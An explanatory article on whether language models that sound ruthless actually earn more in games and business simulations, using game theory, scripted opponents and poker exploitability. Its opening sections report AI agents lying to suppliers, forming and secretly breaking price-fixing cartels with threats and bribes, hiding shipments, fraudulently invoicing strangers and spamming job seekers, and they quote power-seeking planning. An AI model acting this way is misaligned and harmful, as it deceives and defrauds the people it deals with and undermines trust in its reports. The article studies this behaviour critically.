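# Ruthless talk and actual payoff: measuring whether language models that sound like maximizers play games better

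## Words, moves and payoffs

Language models are the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers now also have them play games and run small businesses, some simulated and some real. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys experiments in which models bid in auctions, set prices, bargain, and play hidden-role party games such as Werewolf. A persona prompt tells a model what character to play, such as a patient teacher or a ruthless negotiator. A model told to win at all costs will readily produce maximizing rhetoric, language that presents the speaker as out for the highest possible gain, with threats, boasts and talk of crushing opponents. Finding out whether the model then collects more points or money requires separate tools.

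The testing firm Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, run a simulated vending machine for a year, alone in some runs and alongside rival models with their own machines in others. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* (Miranda, 2026) reports that, in the runs with rivals, Opus 5 used threats and bribes to hold price-fixing pacts together. It promised the model Kimi K3 a pact for the whole year, quietly broke it twelve days later, and waited a week before confessing. It also sent an email with the subject "Let's stop the price war" while its own records showed a plan to keep cutting prices on its most profitable products. Miranda credits such conduct with a record balance of $11,182.

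Ruthlessness probably doesn't explain Opus 5's score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it played alone, with suppliers to lie to but no partners to betray. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since taken the record with an average of $15,515 and, by Andon Labs' account, never lied.

### Prompt, words, moves, payoff

The prompt in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* names the agent Charles Paxton and makes its bank balance at the end of the year the only measure of success. It sets a goal but not a ruthless tone. The agent's words are its emails and written reasoning, its moves are its orders, prices and payments, and its payoff is the final balance. Words also count as a move if the rules of the game attach a consequence to them, as when an email places an order.

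People tend to assume that each of these carries over to the next. Any of the links can break.

A model's words do not always match its prompt. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, through six short games about sharing and cooperation, and had another model rate its answers for altruism. The ratings were about the same with instructions to be selfish as with no instructions, perhaps because the model was already self-interested by default. Opus 5, by contrast, used fierce language without a prompt that called for it.

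A model's words can also change much more than its moves. Sun and Zhang then "steered" the model, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it writes. Their pattern pushed it toward or away from altruism. One of their games was the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how much of $100 to give away. With a firm push away from altruism, the model used the word "utility" about 1.5 times per answer, compared with 0.2 times without steering. Its gifts did not shrink to match, and past a moderate push they grew again. In another game, about paying someone back for a loss, a strong push toward altruism tripled the altruism rating but raised the sum paid by only half. This is one small model, and its answers grow less coherent under strong steering, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to larger models. But a gap has also appeared under ordinary prompting. In *Do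 Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) conclude that a persona prompt alone may change a model's style without much changing its decisions.

Then there are moves that really are harsher and earn nothing. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. One of them, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Another, Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Revenue across all seven was zero, and the experiment cost nearly $3,200, most of it in fees for running the models. (The experimenters voided the invoices immediately, so nobody knows whether a stranger would have paid one.)

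Harsh moves sometimes do pay. Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. Over a whole simulated year, though, conduct and earnings line up poorly:

| Model | Conduct, as Andon Labs describes it | Average final balance, playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied | $15,515 |
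| GPT-6 Sol | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments as a policy | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected collusion about thirty times; lied to suppliers; refused refunds | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.5 | Quoted prices that matched reality | $7,524 |

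These models differ in many ways besides honesty, so their results don't show that honesty raises earnings. Some comparisons point in the opposite direction. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that joined fewer cartels than its predecessors, showed none of their deception, and earned less. Measuring how lying affects earnings would require testing the same model with and without the lies.

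Finally, a high payoff may come mostly from luck or a weak opponent rather than good play. On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, Opus 5 ranks above the older Opus 4.7 by about $245, but with five runs each and margins of error of $2,094 and $1,181, the ranking could easily flip on a rerun. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays paper will win every round against an opponent who always plays rock, but will lose every round to one who always plays scissors.

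### The vocabulary of games

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A game consists of players, the moves open to them, and rules that turn those moves into payoffs. Sun and colleagues describe the simplest kind, the matrix game, in which two players choose at the same time and a table lists what each receives. In an invented example, two owners have vending machines on the same corner, and each sets a high or a low price for the day.

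| | Owner B prices high | Owner B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner A prices high** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **Owner A prices low** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A player's payoff is the points, money or chips they receive under the rules. If A prices low and B prices high, A's payoff is 8.

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a player uses to choose a move in every situation. "Price low on weekdays and high at weekends" is a policy. A language model's policy depends on its prompt and its sampling settings (which control how random its word choices are), so the same model with a new persona prompt may effectively be a different player in the game.

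A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent policy. If B prices high in the last round, A's best response is to price low, which earns 8 instead of 6.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the one-day game, both owners price low at equilibrium, because an owner who raises the price alone gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

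In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss, as when two friends bet a dollar on rock-paper-scissors. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly align. The two owners are playing a mixed-motive game because each would like to undercut the other, but both prefer 6 each to 3 each.

Cheap talk means messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody, such as the email about stopping the price war. Such a message can still be worth a lot of money, but only if it changes what somebody does.

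### What the word "maximizer" claims

Calling a player a maximizer means that its policy π earns at least as high an average payoff as any other policy π′ it could have used. In symbols, V(π, σ) ≥ V(π′, σ) for every such π′, where V(π, σ) is the average payoff that π earns against an opponent who uses policy σ. The claim has to specify which opponents it covers, because a fixed policy that is best against one may be terrible against another. A player who can learn during the game might do well against many opponents, but claiming that it does is a stronger claim.

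A transcript is weak evidence for any of this. Suppose the two owners play for ten days and remember everything. Each day can end in four ways, so an owner could face 1 situation on the first day, 4 on the second, 16 on the third, and so on, for a total of 349,525. A full policy has an answer for every one of them. A transcript of the ten days contains only ten answers, any of which might differ if sampled again. Neither the transcript nor a single win, however large, shows what the alternatives would have earned.

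The more formal measures are meant to provide the missing comparison. Exploitability measures how badly a policy can do against its worst-case opponent, and regret measures how much a player lost by not choosing a better option.

### Beating the other player and earning the most

In a two-player zero-sum game these are the same, because every dollar one player gains is a dollar the opponent loses. In a mixed-motive game they can differ, and the ten-day price game shows by how much. Suppose owner B follows a fixed rule of pricing high on the first day and then copying A's price from the day before.

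If A always prices low, it gets 8 on the first day and 3 on each of the other nine, for a total of 35. B gets 28, so A wins. If A always prices high, both get 60. A no longer beats B, but it gets 25 points more. A's best response is to price high for nine days and low on the last, when B can no longer retaliate. This gives A 62 and B 55. The best policy here is therefore neither the nicest nor the harshest, so it would be hard to identify from how nice or harsh A seems.

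On real scoreboards too, a model can rank first while earning less than it would alone, or even while losing money. In the version of the vending test with rivals, agents may trade and collaborate, but each gets its own score. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games and finished with $10,530 on average, nearly $4,000 less than it made when it had the location to itself. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start real businesses and compete for the most profit. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business, a worse result than leaving the starting capital in the bank.

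The right standard depends on what the model was told. In any game where both sides can gain, an instruction to "win" calls for different play from an instruction to "earn as much as you can". An experimenter who gives one instruction and scores by the other will misjudge the model.

### Two readings of ruthless speech

All this bears on AI risk because people draw opposite conclusions from the same fierce language.

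Some take ruthless talk as a sign of dangerous goal pursuit. Training that rewards success could leave a model with a general tendency to seek more money, more control, or whatever else raises its score, and ruthless talk would express that tendency. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, for example, Claude Fable 5 wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain" while planning how to handle a competitor. Andon Labs classes this as power-seeking. The line also reads as a plan, written with no one to intimidate, which makes it harder to dismiss as a performance.

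Others see imitation, because models learn from a huge amount of human writing, including gangster dramas and Wall Street novels, and a model playing a cutthroat trader may simply be continuing a familiar kind of story. Miranda compares Opus 5's tactics to *The Sopranos*. There is some evidence that models pick up human business habits as well as human phrasing, though it concerns biases rather than fiction. After experiments with 20 models on the vending task, Eugene Soltes told Harvard (2026) that agents "reproduce the same myopic and biased behaviors we associate with people."

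The two readings predict different payoffs. If the model talks ruthlessly because it is pursuing a goal effectively, it should earn at least as much as it does under a neutral prompt, and it should drop the threats wherever they lower its payoff. If the talk is imitation, its payoff should be about the same as under the neutral prompt, or lower wherever the role calls for a move that hurts its payoff. Bargaining is an obvious test, since a threat can lead to an impasse, where the negotiation ends without a deal.

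The prediction could fail because a model might pursue a goal badly and earn as little as one that is only playing a part, or imitate a competent negotiator and earn a lot. A better test is probably to change the payoffs and keep the story the same. The model's moves should change if it is pursuing the goal and stay the same if it is imitating a character. Neither reading makes the conduct harmless, since an invoice for work nobody did is fraudulent even if the model that sent it was playing a part. If the model is pursuing the goal, a quiet tone is weak reassurance, because an effective maximizer has no particular reason to sound like one.

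## Playing against opponents with fixed rules

In the vending test with rivals, every rival is another language model. If a ruthless persona prompt raised one agent's balance, the agent might have set better prices, or its emails might have led the rivals to set worse ones, and the balance alone wouldn't show which. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by replacing the rivals with scripted opponents, which follow rules fixed in advance and don't use a language model.

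### Why the opponent should be a script

Most of these experiments use the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game the two vending-machine owners were playing. A high price was cooperation and a low price was defection. On any single day, an owner earned more by pricing low, but both earned more if both priced high than if both priced low.

An experimenter can measure how a ruthless persona affects payoff by comparing V(ruthless, σ) with V(neutral, σ), the average payoffs of the same model under two prompts against an opponent with policy σ. The comparison works only if σ is the same both times. The best-known script, Tit-for-Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, as owner B did with prices. Its moves differ against harsh and mild players, but its rule stays the same, so anyone can work out its responses beforehand. A language model with an unchanged prompt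 also has a policy, but nobody can write it down. The model may react to the tone of a message as well as to the moves, and its developer may update it between runs.

The problem is worse when every player gets the persona. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, told GPT-3.5 that it was a selfish and greedy assistant, and its overall score across eight games fell from 45.9 to 37.8 out of 100. But all ten players in each game were copies of the same model with the same role. In one game, they bid for shares of 100 gold coins, and nobody gets anything if the bids add up to more than 100. A greedy bidder can do well when the other nine bid modestly, but not when all ten are greedy. The lower score is therefore weak evidence about how selfishness affects a single player's results.

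*NetworkGames* (2025) had language models with sixteen different personality prompts play 20-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against one another. "Thinking" personalities averaged 45.54 points and "Feeling" ones 41.17. Opponents tended to earn more against Feeling types, so some of the Thinking types' lead probably came from playing generous partners, and it might have been smaller with fewer of them in the field.

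### How the test runs

The experimenter first chooses a panel of scripts. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used ten classic ones. Besides Tit-for-Tat, these included Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match; Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which repeats a move that has just earned a good payoff and otherwise switches; and a script that chose at random. The best play depends on the script. A player who has defected can restore cooperation with Tit-for-Tat but not with Grim Trigger. A player's moves have no effect on a random opponent, so the best reply to it is to defect every time.

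The model being tested sees the payoffs and the history of the match, but not the name of the script it is playing against. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and included 13 scripts for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with random pairs of letters, such as J and F, so a model couldn't pick a move because its name sounded nice.

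One match per script is rarely enough, because language models and some scripts make partly random choices. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) repeated every pairing with 20 random seeds. Affonso ran only one match per pairing for nine of the strongest models, which is enough to reveal large differences between models but not small ones.

The experimenter computes the best response to each script, which takes only arithmetic if the script is simple, and compares the model's payoff with what that response would earn. A ruthless persona has helped if it brings the model's payoff closer to that amount than a neutral prompt does.

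### Ten rounds, worked through

One example is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players know the number of rounds. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The panel of opponents has three scripts: one that always cooperates, one that plays Tit-for-Tat, and one that always defects.

| Player | Against the unconditional cooperator | Against Tit-for-Tat | Against the constant defector | Total |
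|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 50 | 14 | 10 | 74 |
| Plays Tit-for-Tat | 30 | 30 | 9 | 69 |
| Best response to each script | 50 | 32 | 10 | 92 |

A player that always defects earns 5 points a round against the unconditional cooperator. Against Tit-for-Tat, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. A player that uses Tit-for-Tat earns 3 points a round against both the unconditional cooperator and Tit-for-Tat, and loses only the first round to the constant defector.

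The best response to Tit-for-Tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, as it was for owner A against owner B. Here that earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Defecting any earlier would lower the total by at least one point, because Tit-for-Tat would retaliate.

On this panel, the ruthless player, which always defects, beats Tit-for-Tat by 74 to 69. Without the unconditional cooperator, it loses by 24 to 39. Each unconditional cooperator puts the ruthless player 20 points ahead of Tit-for-Tat, each Tit-for-Tat opponent puts it 16 behind, and each opponent that always defects puts it 1 ahead. An experimenter could therefore make either player score higher by choosing which opponents to include.

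No player can collect all 92 points without knowing who the opponent is, because the best response to the unconditional cooperator starts with defection and the best response to Tit-for-Tat starts with cooperation. But a player who knows which three scripts are on the panel can get 89. The player defects in round one and keeps defecting if the opponent also defected. Otherwise, it cooperates in round two. If the opponent defects in that round, it is Tit-for-Tat; if not, it is the unconditional cooperator. The player then switches to the best response for the remaining rounds and ends up with 48, 31 and 10 points from the three matches. This policy looks ruthless in round one and conciliatory in round two. It beats constant defection by 15 points because it identifies the opponent.

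Real models resemble different rows of the table. In Affonso's ten-round games about cooperation, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and never in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, and GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round. Affonso describes Gemini 3 Pro as a strategic exploiter and Opus 4.6 as a model for which cooperation may be an end in itself. But against Tit-for-Tat, a player gives up only 2 points by cooperating in the last round, compared with 18 by defecting from the start. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 would therefore be much closer in payoff than those descriptions suggest, and GPT-5 Nano, the most consistently harsh of the three, would earn the least.

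Words did track moves in one respect. The Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation through round nine and switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. (Regret, which scores single decisions, can give a different reading of the same ten rounds.)

### The length of the match

Which strategy scores higher also depends on how long the players expect the match to last. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave each match a fixed chance of ending after every round, told the players that chance, and capped matches at 30 rounds. With a 10% chance of ending, a player who always cooperates with Tit-for-Tat can expect about 29 points, and one who always defects about 14. With a 75% chance, most matches last a single round, and the player who always defects can expect 5.3 points, compared with 4 for the one who always cooperates.

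Payne and Alloui-Cros entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in tournaments with the ten scripts. After each phase, players that scored well gained copies and players that scored badly lost them. Both models received identical prompts asking for the highest total score, so when Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini "ruthless", they mean its moves rather than a persona. Gemini also adapted to match length, cooperating 85% of the time in the long matches and 2% in the short ones. GPT-4o mini cooperated 88% of the time in the long matches and 96% in the short ones.

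In the short matches, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini died out. In the long matches, GPT-4o mini gained one copy and Gemini gained none. Gemini's occasional defections lowered its score against Grim Trigger. It averaged 21.9 points a match against that strategy, compared with 37.7 against the more forgiving Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.

The takeover makes the difference in payoffs look larger than it was. In the short matches, Gemini averaged 2.207 points per move and GPT-4o mini 2.171, a difference of less than 2%. The tournament's rule for adding copies squares each player's relative score, which magnifies small leads. Each tournament ran only once. The two models also played each other as well as the scripts, so not every opponent followed fixed rules.

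### The ruthless equities trader

Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma tests against scripts described so far, *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) varied the model's persona. It used an early form of the design, with versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. Its fifteen role prompts fell into five groups: competitive, cooperative, altruistic, selfish, and control. The competitive prompts included "a ruthless equities trader" and an athlete determined to win at any cost. The control prompts included "You are a helpful assistant."

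Each role played six-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against four scripts: an unconditional cooperator, a constant defector, Tit-for-Tat, and a version of Tit-for-Tat that opens with a defection. Phelps and Russell also randomly varied surface features of the prompt, such as capital letters and the partner's pronoun, which was a sensible precaution because the effect of a persona can easily reverse. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that Gemini and Claude cooperated more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one when payoffs were small fractions of a point.

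The roles changed how the models played as well as what they said. The competitive group cooperated in 34% of rounds, the selfish group in 41%, the control group in 56%, the cooperative group in 62% and the altruistic group in 67%.

Phelps and Russell analysed how often each role cooperated, not what it earned, so their analysis doesn't show whether the ruthless trader made more money. The payoffs were $7 for a lone defector, $5 each for mutual cooperation, $3 each for mutual defection and $0 for a lone cooperator. With these payoffs, a player who always defects would collect $100 from the four scripts, Tit-for-Tat would collect $96, and a player who always cooperates would collect $85. Harshness could have paid slightly on this panel, but only if it came at the right moments. A player that cooperates with the unconditional cooperator and defects against Tit-for-Tat makes the wrong choice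 against both, though its overall cooperation rate may look reasonable.

The prompt also gave the model two instructions, which were to earn as much money as possible and to make decisions consistent with its role. When a model playing an altruist gave money away, it followed the second but disobeyed the first.

### Ruthlessness written as a program

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, measured payoffs and avoided the randomness of language models by having them write programs. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in plain English, with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. GPT-4o then turned each strategy into Python code. For each model and prompt style, they collected 25 programs per attitude and played them in matches of 1,000 rounds.

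This approach turns the persona into a script that anyone can read and that can play any number of matches without further calls to the model. It is also easy to check whether the persona's attitude affected the moves, and it did. GPT-4o's aggressive programs cooperated in 26% to 30% of rounds, depending on the opponent's attitude, while its cooperative programs almost always cooperated with one another.

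Willis and colleagues then entered the attitudes in a tournament against 11 standard human-written programs, including Tit-for-Tat and a random player. For each match, they picked one of each attitude's 25 programs at random, and they ran the tournament 200 times. The cooperative and neutral attitudes did well for both models, and the aggressive attitude did poorly. They note that aggression might do better against other opponents, and the ten-round table shows how easily that can happen.

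They also played each model's programs against one another. With the basic prompt, the average payoffs per round were as follows.

| Attitude of the player | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4o, cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| GPT-4o, neutral | 1.55 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aggressive | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
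| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperative | 1.41 | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neutral | 1.47 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

GPT-4o's aggressive programs earned 2.09 points a round against cooperative programs, which earned 1.55. They outscored their opponents but earned almost a third less than the 3.00 points that cooperative programs earned against the same opponents. Claude's aggressive programs did worse still, earning 1.42 against cooperative opponents that earned 1.41. They halved both sides' payoffs and gained practically no advantage. One possible reason is that Claude's strategies often compared their own running total with the opponent's, which is natural when trying to beat someone but a distraction when trying to earn as much as possible.

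Against aggressive programs, GPT-4o's aggressive programs did earn more than its cooperative ones, 1.81 to 1.55. With neutral programs excluded, a player would earn more from aggression than from cooperation only if at least 78% of its opponents were aggressive.

In another version of the experiment, the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies before anyone turned them into code. GPT-4o's aggressive programs then earned 2.57 against cooperative opponents instead of 2.09, and the opponents' payoff rose from 1.55 to 2.53. The rewritten programs improved mainly by cooperating more, and they also did much better against the human-written programs. In the head-to-head matches, they still earned less than cooperative programs did against every kind of opponent, including aggressive ones.

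When Willis and colleagues gave every move a 10% chance of being swapped for its opposite, the scores of Claude's cooperative programs playing one another fell from 2.99 points a round to 2.07, because the programs often treated accidental moves as attacks. Even so, aggression had no advantage over cooperation against any type of opponent.

These results are about a model's ability to write down a policy. A model that plays move by move might be harsher or milder than the program it would write. Both of these models are also now old.

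### Hundreds of selfish programs

A follow-up, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to large groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 programs per attitude per game, with two attitudes (selfish and collective) and three games, for a total of 9,216. Each attitude came in four wordings so that the result would not depend on a single word.

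The public goods game is the simplest of the games. In every round, each player either keeps one point or contributes it to a common pot, which is doubled and divided equally among all players. Everyone gets 2 points if all contribute and 1 point if nobody does. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half of the point it gave. In a group of 64, it gets back only about 0.03 points, so almost all of the benefit goes to the other players.

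Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 AI assistant users, who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who had earned more. In groups of 64, about 89% of users ended up selfish, and the average payoff in the public goods game fell to about 1.04 points a round, barely above the minimum. In groups of four, about 60% ended up selfish, and the average payoff was about 1.65. Large groups also ended up mostly selfish and did poorly in the other two games, where players had to prevent a disaster or share a resource such as a forest.

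Selfishness spread because selfish users earned more than the contributors around them, but everyone ended up with less than if everyone had cooperated. An experimenter who measured only how players' payoffs compared with others in their group would have judged selfishness the better policy at every step.

The word "selfish" also produced different policies in different models. In the public goods game, groups of only Gemini's selfish programs still did fairly well, because those programs often cooperated until the last round. GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish programs brought their groups close to the worst possible result. Comparing "selfish" with "collective" therefore partly measures how each model interprets the words.

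### Working out who the opponent is

The 89-point policy in the ten-round game depends on identifying the opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested whether a model can do this. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it answers, played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five hidden scripts, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 70% and included the last ten rounds.

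Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it, in multiple-choice form, which type of opponent it was facing and which move it would make. They read the answers from the probabilities the model gave to each option. The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those at the end.

| Script | Identifies the opponent: before → after | Probability of the best move: before → after |
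|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Constant defector | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim Trigger | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning made the model play much better against four of the scripted opponents and much worse against Tit-for-Tat. After a few rounds of mutual defection, the recent history looked like a match against a constant defector, and the model concluded that it was playing one. In 94.6% of the Tit-for-Tat rounds where its final identification was wrong, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning.

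After a run of mutual defection with Tit-for-Tat, a player who goes back to cooperating can expect another 7 points from the match, while one who keeps defecting can expect 3.3. Switching back means scoring one point less in that round, so a player who wrongly believes the opponent always defects has no reason to do it.

The high scores against the random player and Grim Trigger are less impressive than they look. The model rarely identified either script. It tended to defect when unsure, which happens to be the best move against a random player. Against Grim Trigger, defecting is the best move only after an earlier defection has triggered it. At the start of a match, cooperating throughout is worth 10 expected points and defecting throughout 7.3. A model that defects too early can therefore lower its total payoff and still be credited with the "best" move for many rounds afterward. A harsh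 persona could get undeserved credit in the same way, so the payoff for the whole match is a safer measure than the share of correct moves.

### What scripts leave out

The Prisoner's Dilemma, Tit-for-Tat and the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 appear in many textbooks, and models have been trained on many of them, so a good score may show that a model has memorized the right answer. Disguising the game is of limited help. Willis and colleagues gave their models stories about trade negotiations and similar situations without game theory vocabulary, and report that the models still responded with standard game theory strategies.

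A better check is to change the numbers so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. When Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, it adjusted properly in some games but not others. In a game about whether to visit a bar that might be crowded, it went about half the time regardless of how many people the bar could hold. Random match endings, as in Payne and Alloui-Cros, also make a memorized answer less useful, because the best policy changes with the probability of another round.

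Scripts are also more predictable than the people and models that an agent would meet outside the laboratory. Tit-for-Tat keeps the same rule however often it is tested or betrayed, and it doesn't warn other players. More importantly for ruthless talk, the scripts in these experiments respond only to moves, so threats have no effect on them. They can therefore be used to measure whether a persona improves a model's decisions, but not whether its language frightens opponents into concessions. A ruthless persona that earned nothing extra against scripts might still earn more from an opponent that reads its messages, or drive that opponent away.

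Finally, a panel can reward a player for exploiting one opponent's flaw. In the ten-round game, constant defection gets 50 of its 74 points from a script that never retaliates, and few real trading partners are that passive. Reporting the payoff against each script separately reveals this, while a panel average would hide it. Even a policy that does well against every script on the panel may lose badly to an opponent built to beat it, a risk that exploitability measures.

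## Equilibrium benchmarks and exploitability

Exploitability measures a policy against the worst possible opponent, one who knows the policy (but not the hidden cards) and plays the best response to it. The result therefore doesn't depend on a panel of scripted opponents.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a policy π is

E(π) = v* − min_σ V(π, σ)

As before, V(π, σ) is π's average payoff against σ. The term min_σ V(π, σ) is π's lowest average payoff across all opponent policies. In a zero-sum game, the opponent policy that produces this minimum is also the opponent's best response. The value of the game, v*, is the average payoff that an equilibrium policy guarantees from the same seat. E(π) is never negative, and it is zero only if π is an equilibrium policy. In rock-paper-scissors, v* is 0, and always making the same move has an exploitability of 1 per round.

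### A three-card poker game

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The first player either bets one more chip or checks, which means passing without a bet. After a check, the second player may also check or bet. A player facing a bet can call by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

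Suppose the first player bets every hand, as a ruthless persona might. Against an opponent who always folds, this wins 1 chip per hand, and no policy could do better.

The best response is to call with a king, which wins 2 chips, and to fold a jack, which loses 1. With a queen, the opponent knows the bettor is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. Calling breaks even on average, while folding loses 1, so the opponent calls. The three cards are equally likely, so the bettor's average payoff is (−2 + 0 + 1) / 3 = −1/3.

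The first seat is at a slight disadvantage in this game, and equilibrium play from that seat guarantees −1/18 of a chip per hand. The exploitability of always betting is therefore −1/18 − (−1/3) = 5/18, or about 0.28 chips per hand.

### Bluffing at a set rate

Equilibrium play also includes bluffing. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) lists the equilibrium policies for Kuhn poker. After the first player checks, the second player always bets a king, always checks a queen, and bets a jack one time in three, although a jack can't win if the first player calls.

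The one-in-three bluffing rate comes from the first player's decision with a queen. If the second player bets every king and a fraction b of jacks, calling earns (2b − 2) / (1 + b) on average and folding earns −1. These are equal when b = 1/3. The first player does better by always calling with the queen if the second player bluffs more often than that, and by folding if the second player bluffs less often. The rate depends on the sizes of the pot and the bet, not on the second player's nerve.

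The first player has more freedom. In equilibrium, this player can bet jacks at any rate from zero to one in three, as long as they bet kings three times as often. An equilibrium player in this seat may therefore bluff regularly or never.

Murgoci and colleagues also calculated how much several fixed policies lose. The table shows four of them, with losses averaged over both seats. This cancels out the seats' advantages, so the last column is each policy's exploitability.

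| Fixed policy | How it plays | Chips lost per hand to an equilibrium player | Chips lost per hand to its best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | Never bets or calls | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| Always-bet | Bets or calls with every card | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Maniac | Bets every jack and king; calls with queens | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| Nit | Bets and calls only with kings | 0.000 | 0.250 |

The maniac bluffs with every jack and the nit never bluffs, yet they are equally exploitable. Counting bluffs would put them at opposite ends of a scale without showing that either plays badly. (A bluff here is a bet. Bluffs in words need a different method, because someone has to decide what the words claimed.)

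### Computing the best response and the equilibrium

A program finds an exact best response by working backwards from the end of the game. The responder can't see the opponent's card, so it must play the same way in situations it can't tell apart. At each decision, the program weights every card the opponent could hold by how often the opponent's fixed policy would have reached that point with that card, then picks the action with the highest average payoff. The reasoning about the queen above is one step of this calculation.

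The same problem can be written as a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum under simple constraints. The first player in Kuhn poker has six decisions with two options each, so there are 64 complete policies without random choices. The "sequence form" avoids listing them by assigning a number to each of the 12 sequences of moves the player can make with a particular card, such as checking a queen and then calling. Each number is the probability that the player's own choices produce that sequence, and the constraints keep the numbers consistent. For instance, the probabilities of "check, then call" and "check, then fold" must add up to the probability of "check".

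Against a fixed opponent, the average payoff is a weighted sum of these numbers, so standard linear programming software can find the exact maximum. A slightly larger linear program finds an equilibrium policy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff against all opponents. This works for much bigger games than Kuhn poker because the number of sequences grows in proportion to the game's size, while the number of complete policies grows exponentially.

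Larger games usually call for counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). As Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) explain in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, the algorithm plays a game repeatedly and, for each decision, adds up how much more each action would have earned than the policy did. It weights these amounts by how likely the cards and the opponent's moves were to lead to that decision. In the next pass, it favours the actions with the largest positive totals.

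In Kuhn poker, both players might start by choosing at random. A first player who has checked a queen and faces a bet would then earn 0 by calling and −1 by folding, so the algorithm shifts toward calling. Bluffing with a jack now costs the second player more, so the second player bluffs less, which makes calling less attractive again. The policies can go on chasing each other like this, but in a two-player zero-sum game their averages over all passes approach an equilibrium. In 2015, the program Cepheus used a form of CFR to play two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, with an exploitability of about 0.001 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.)

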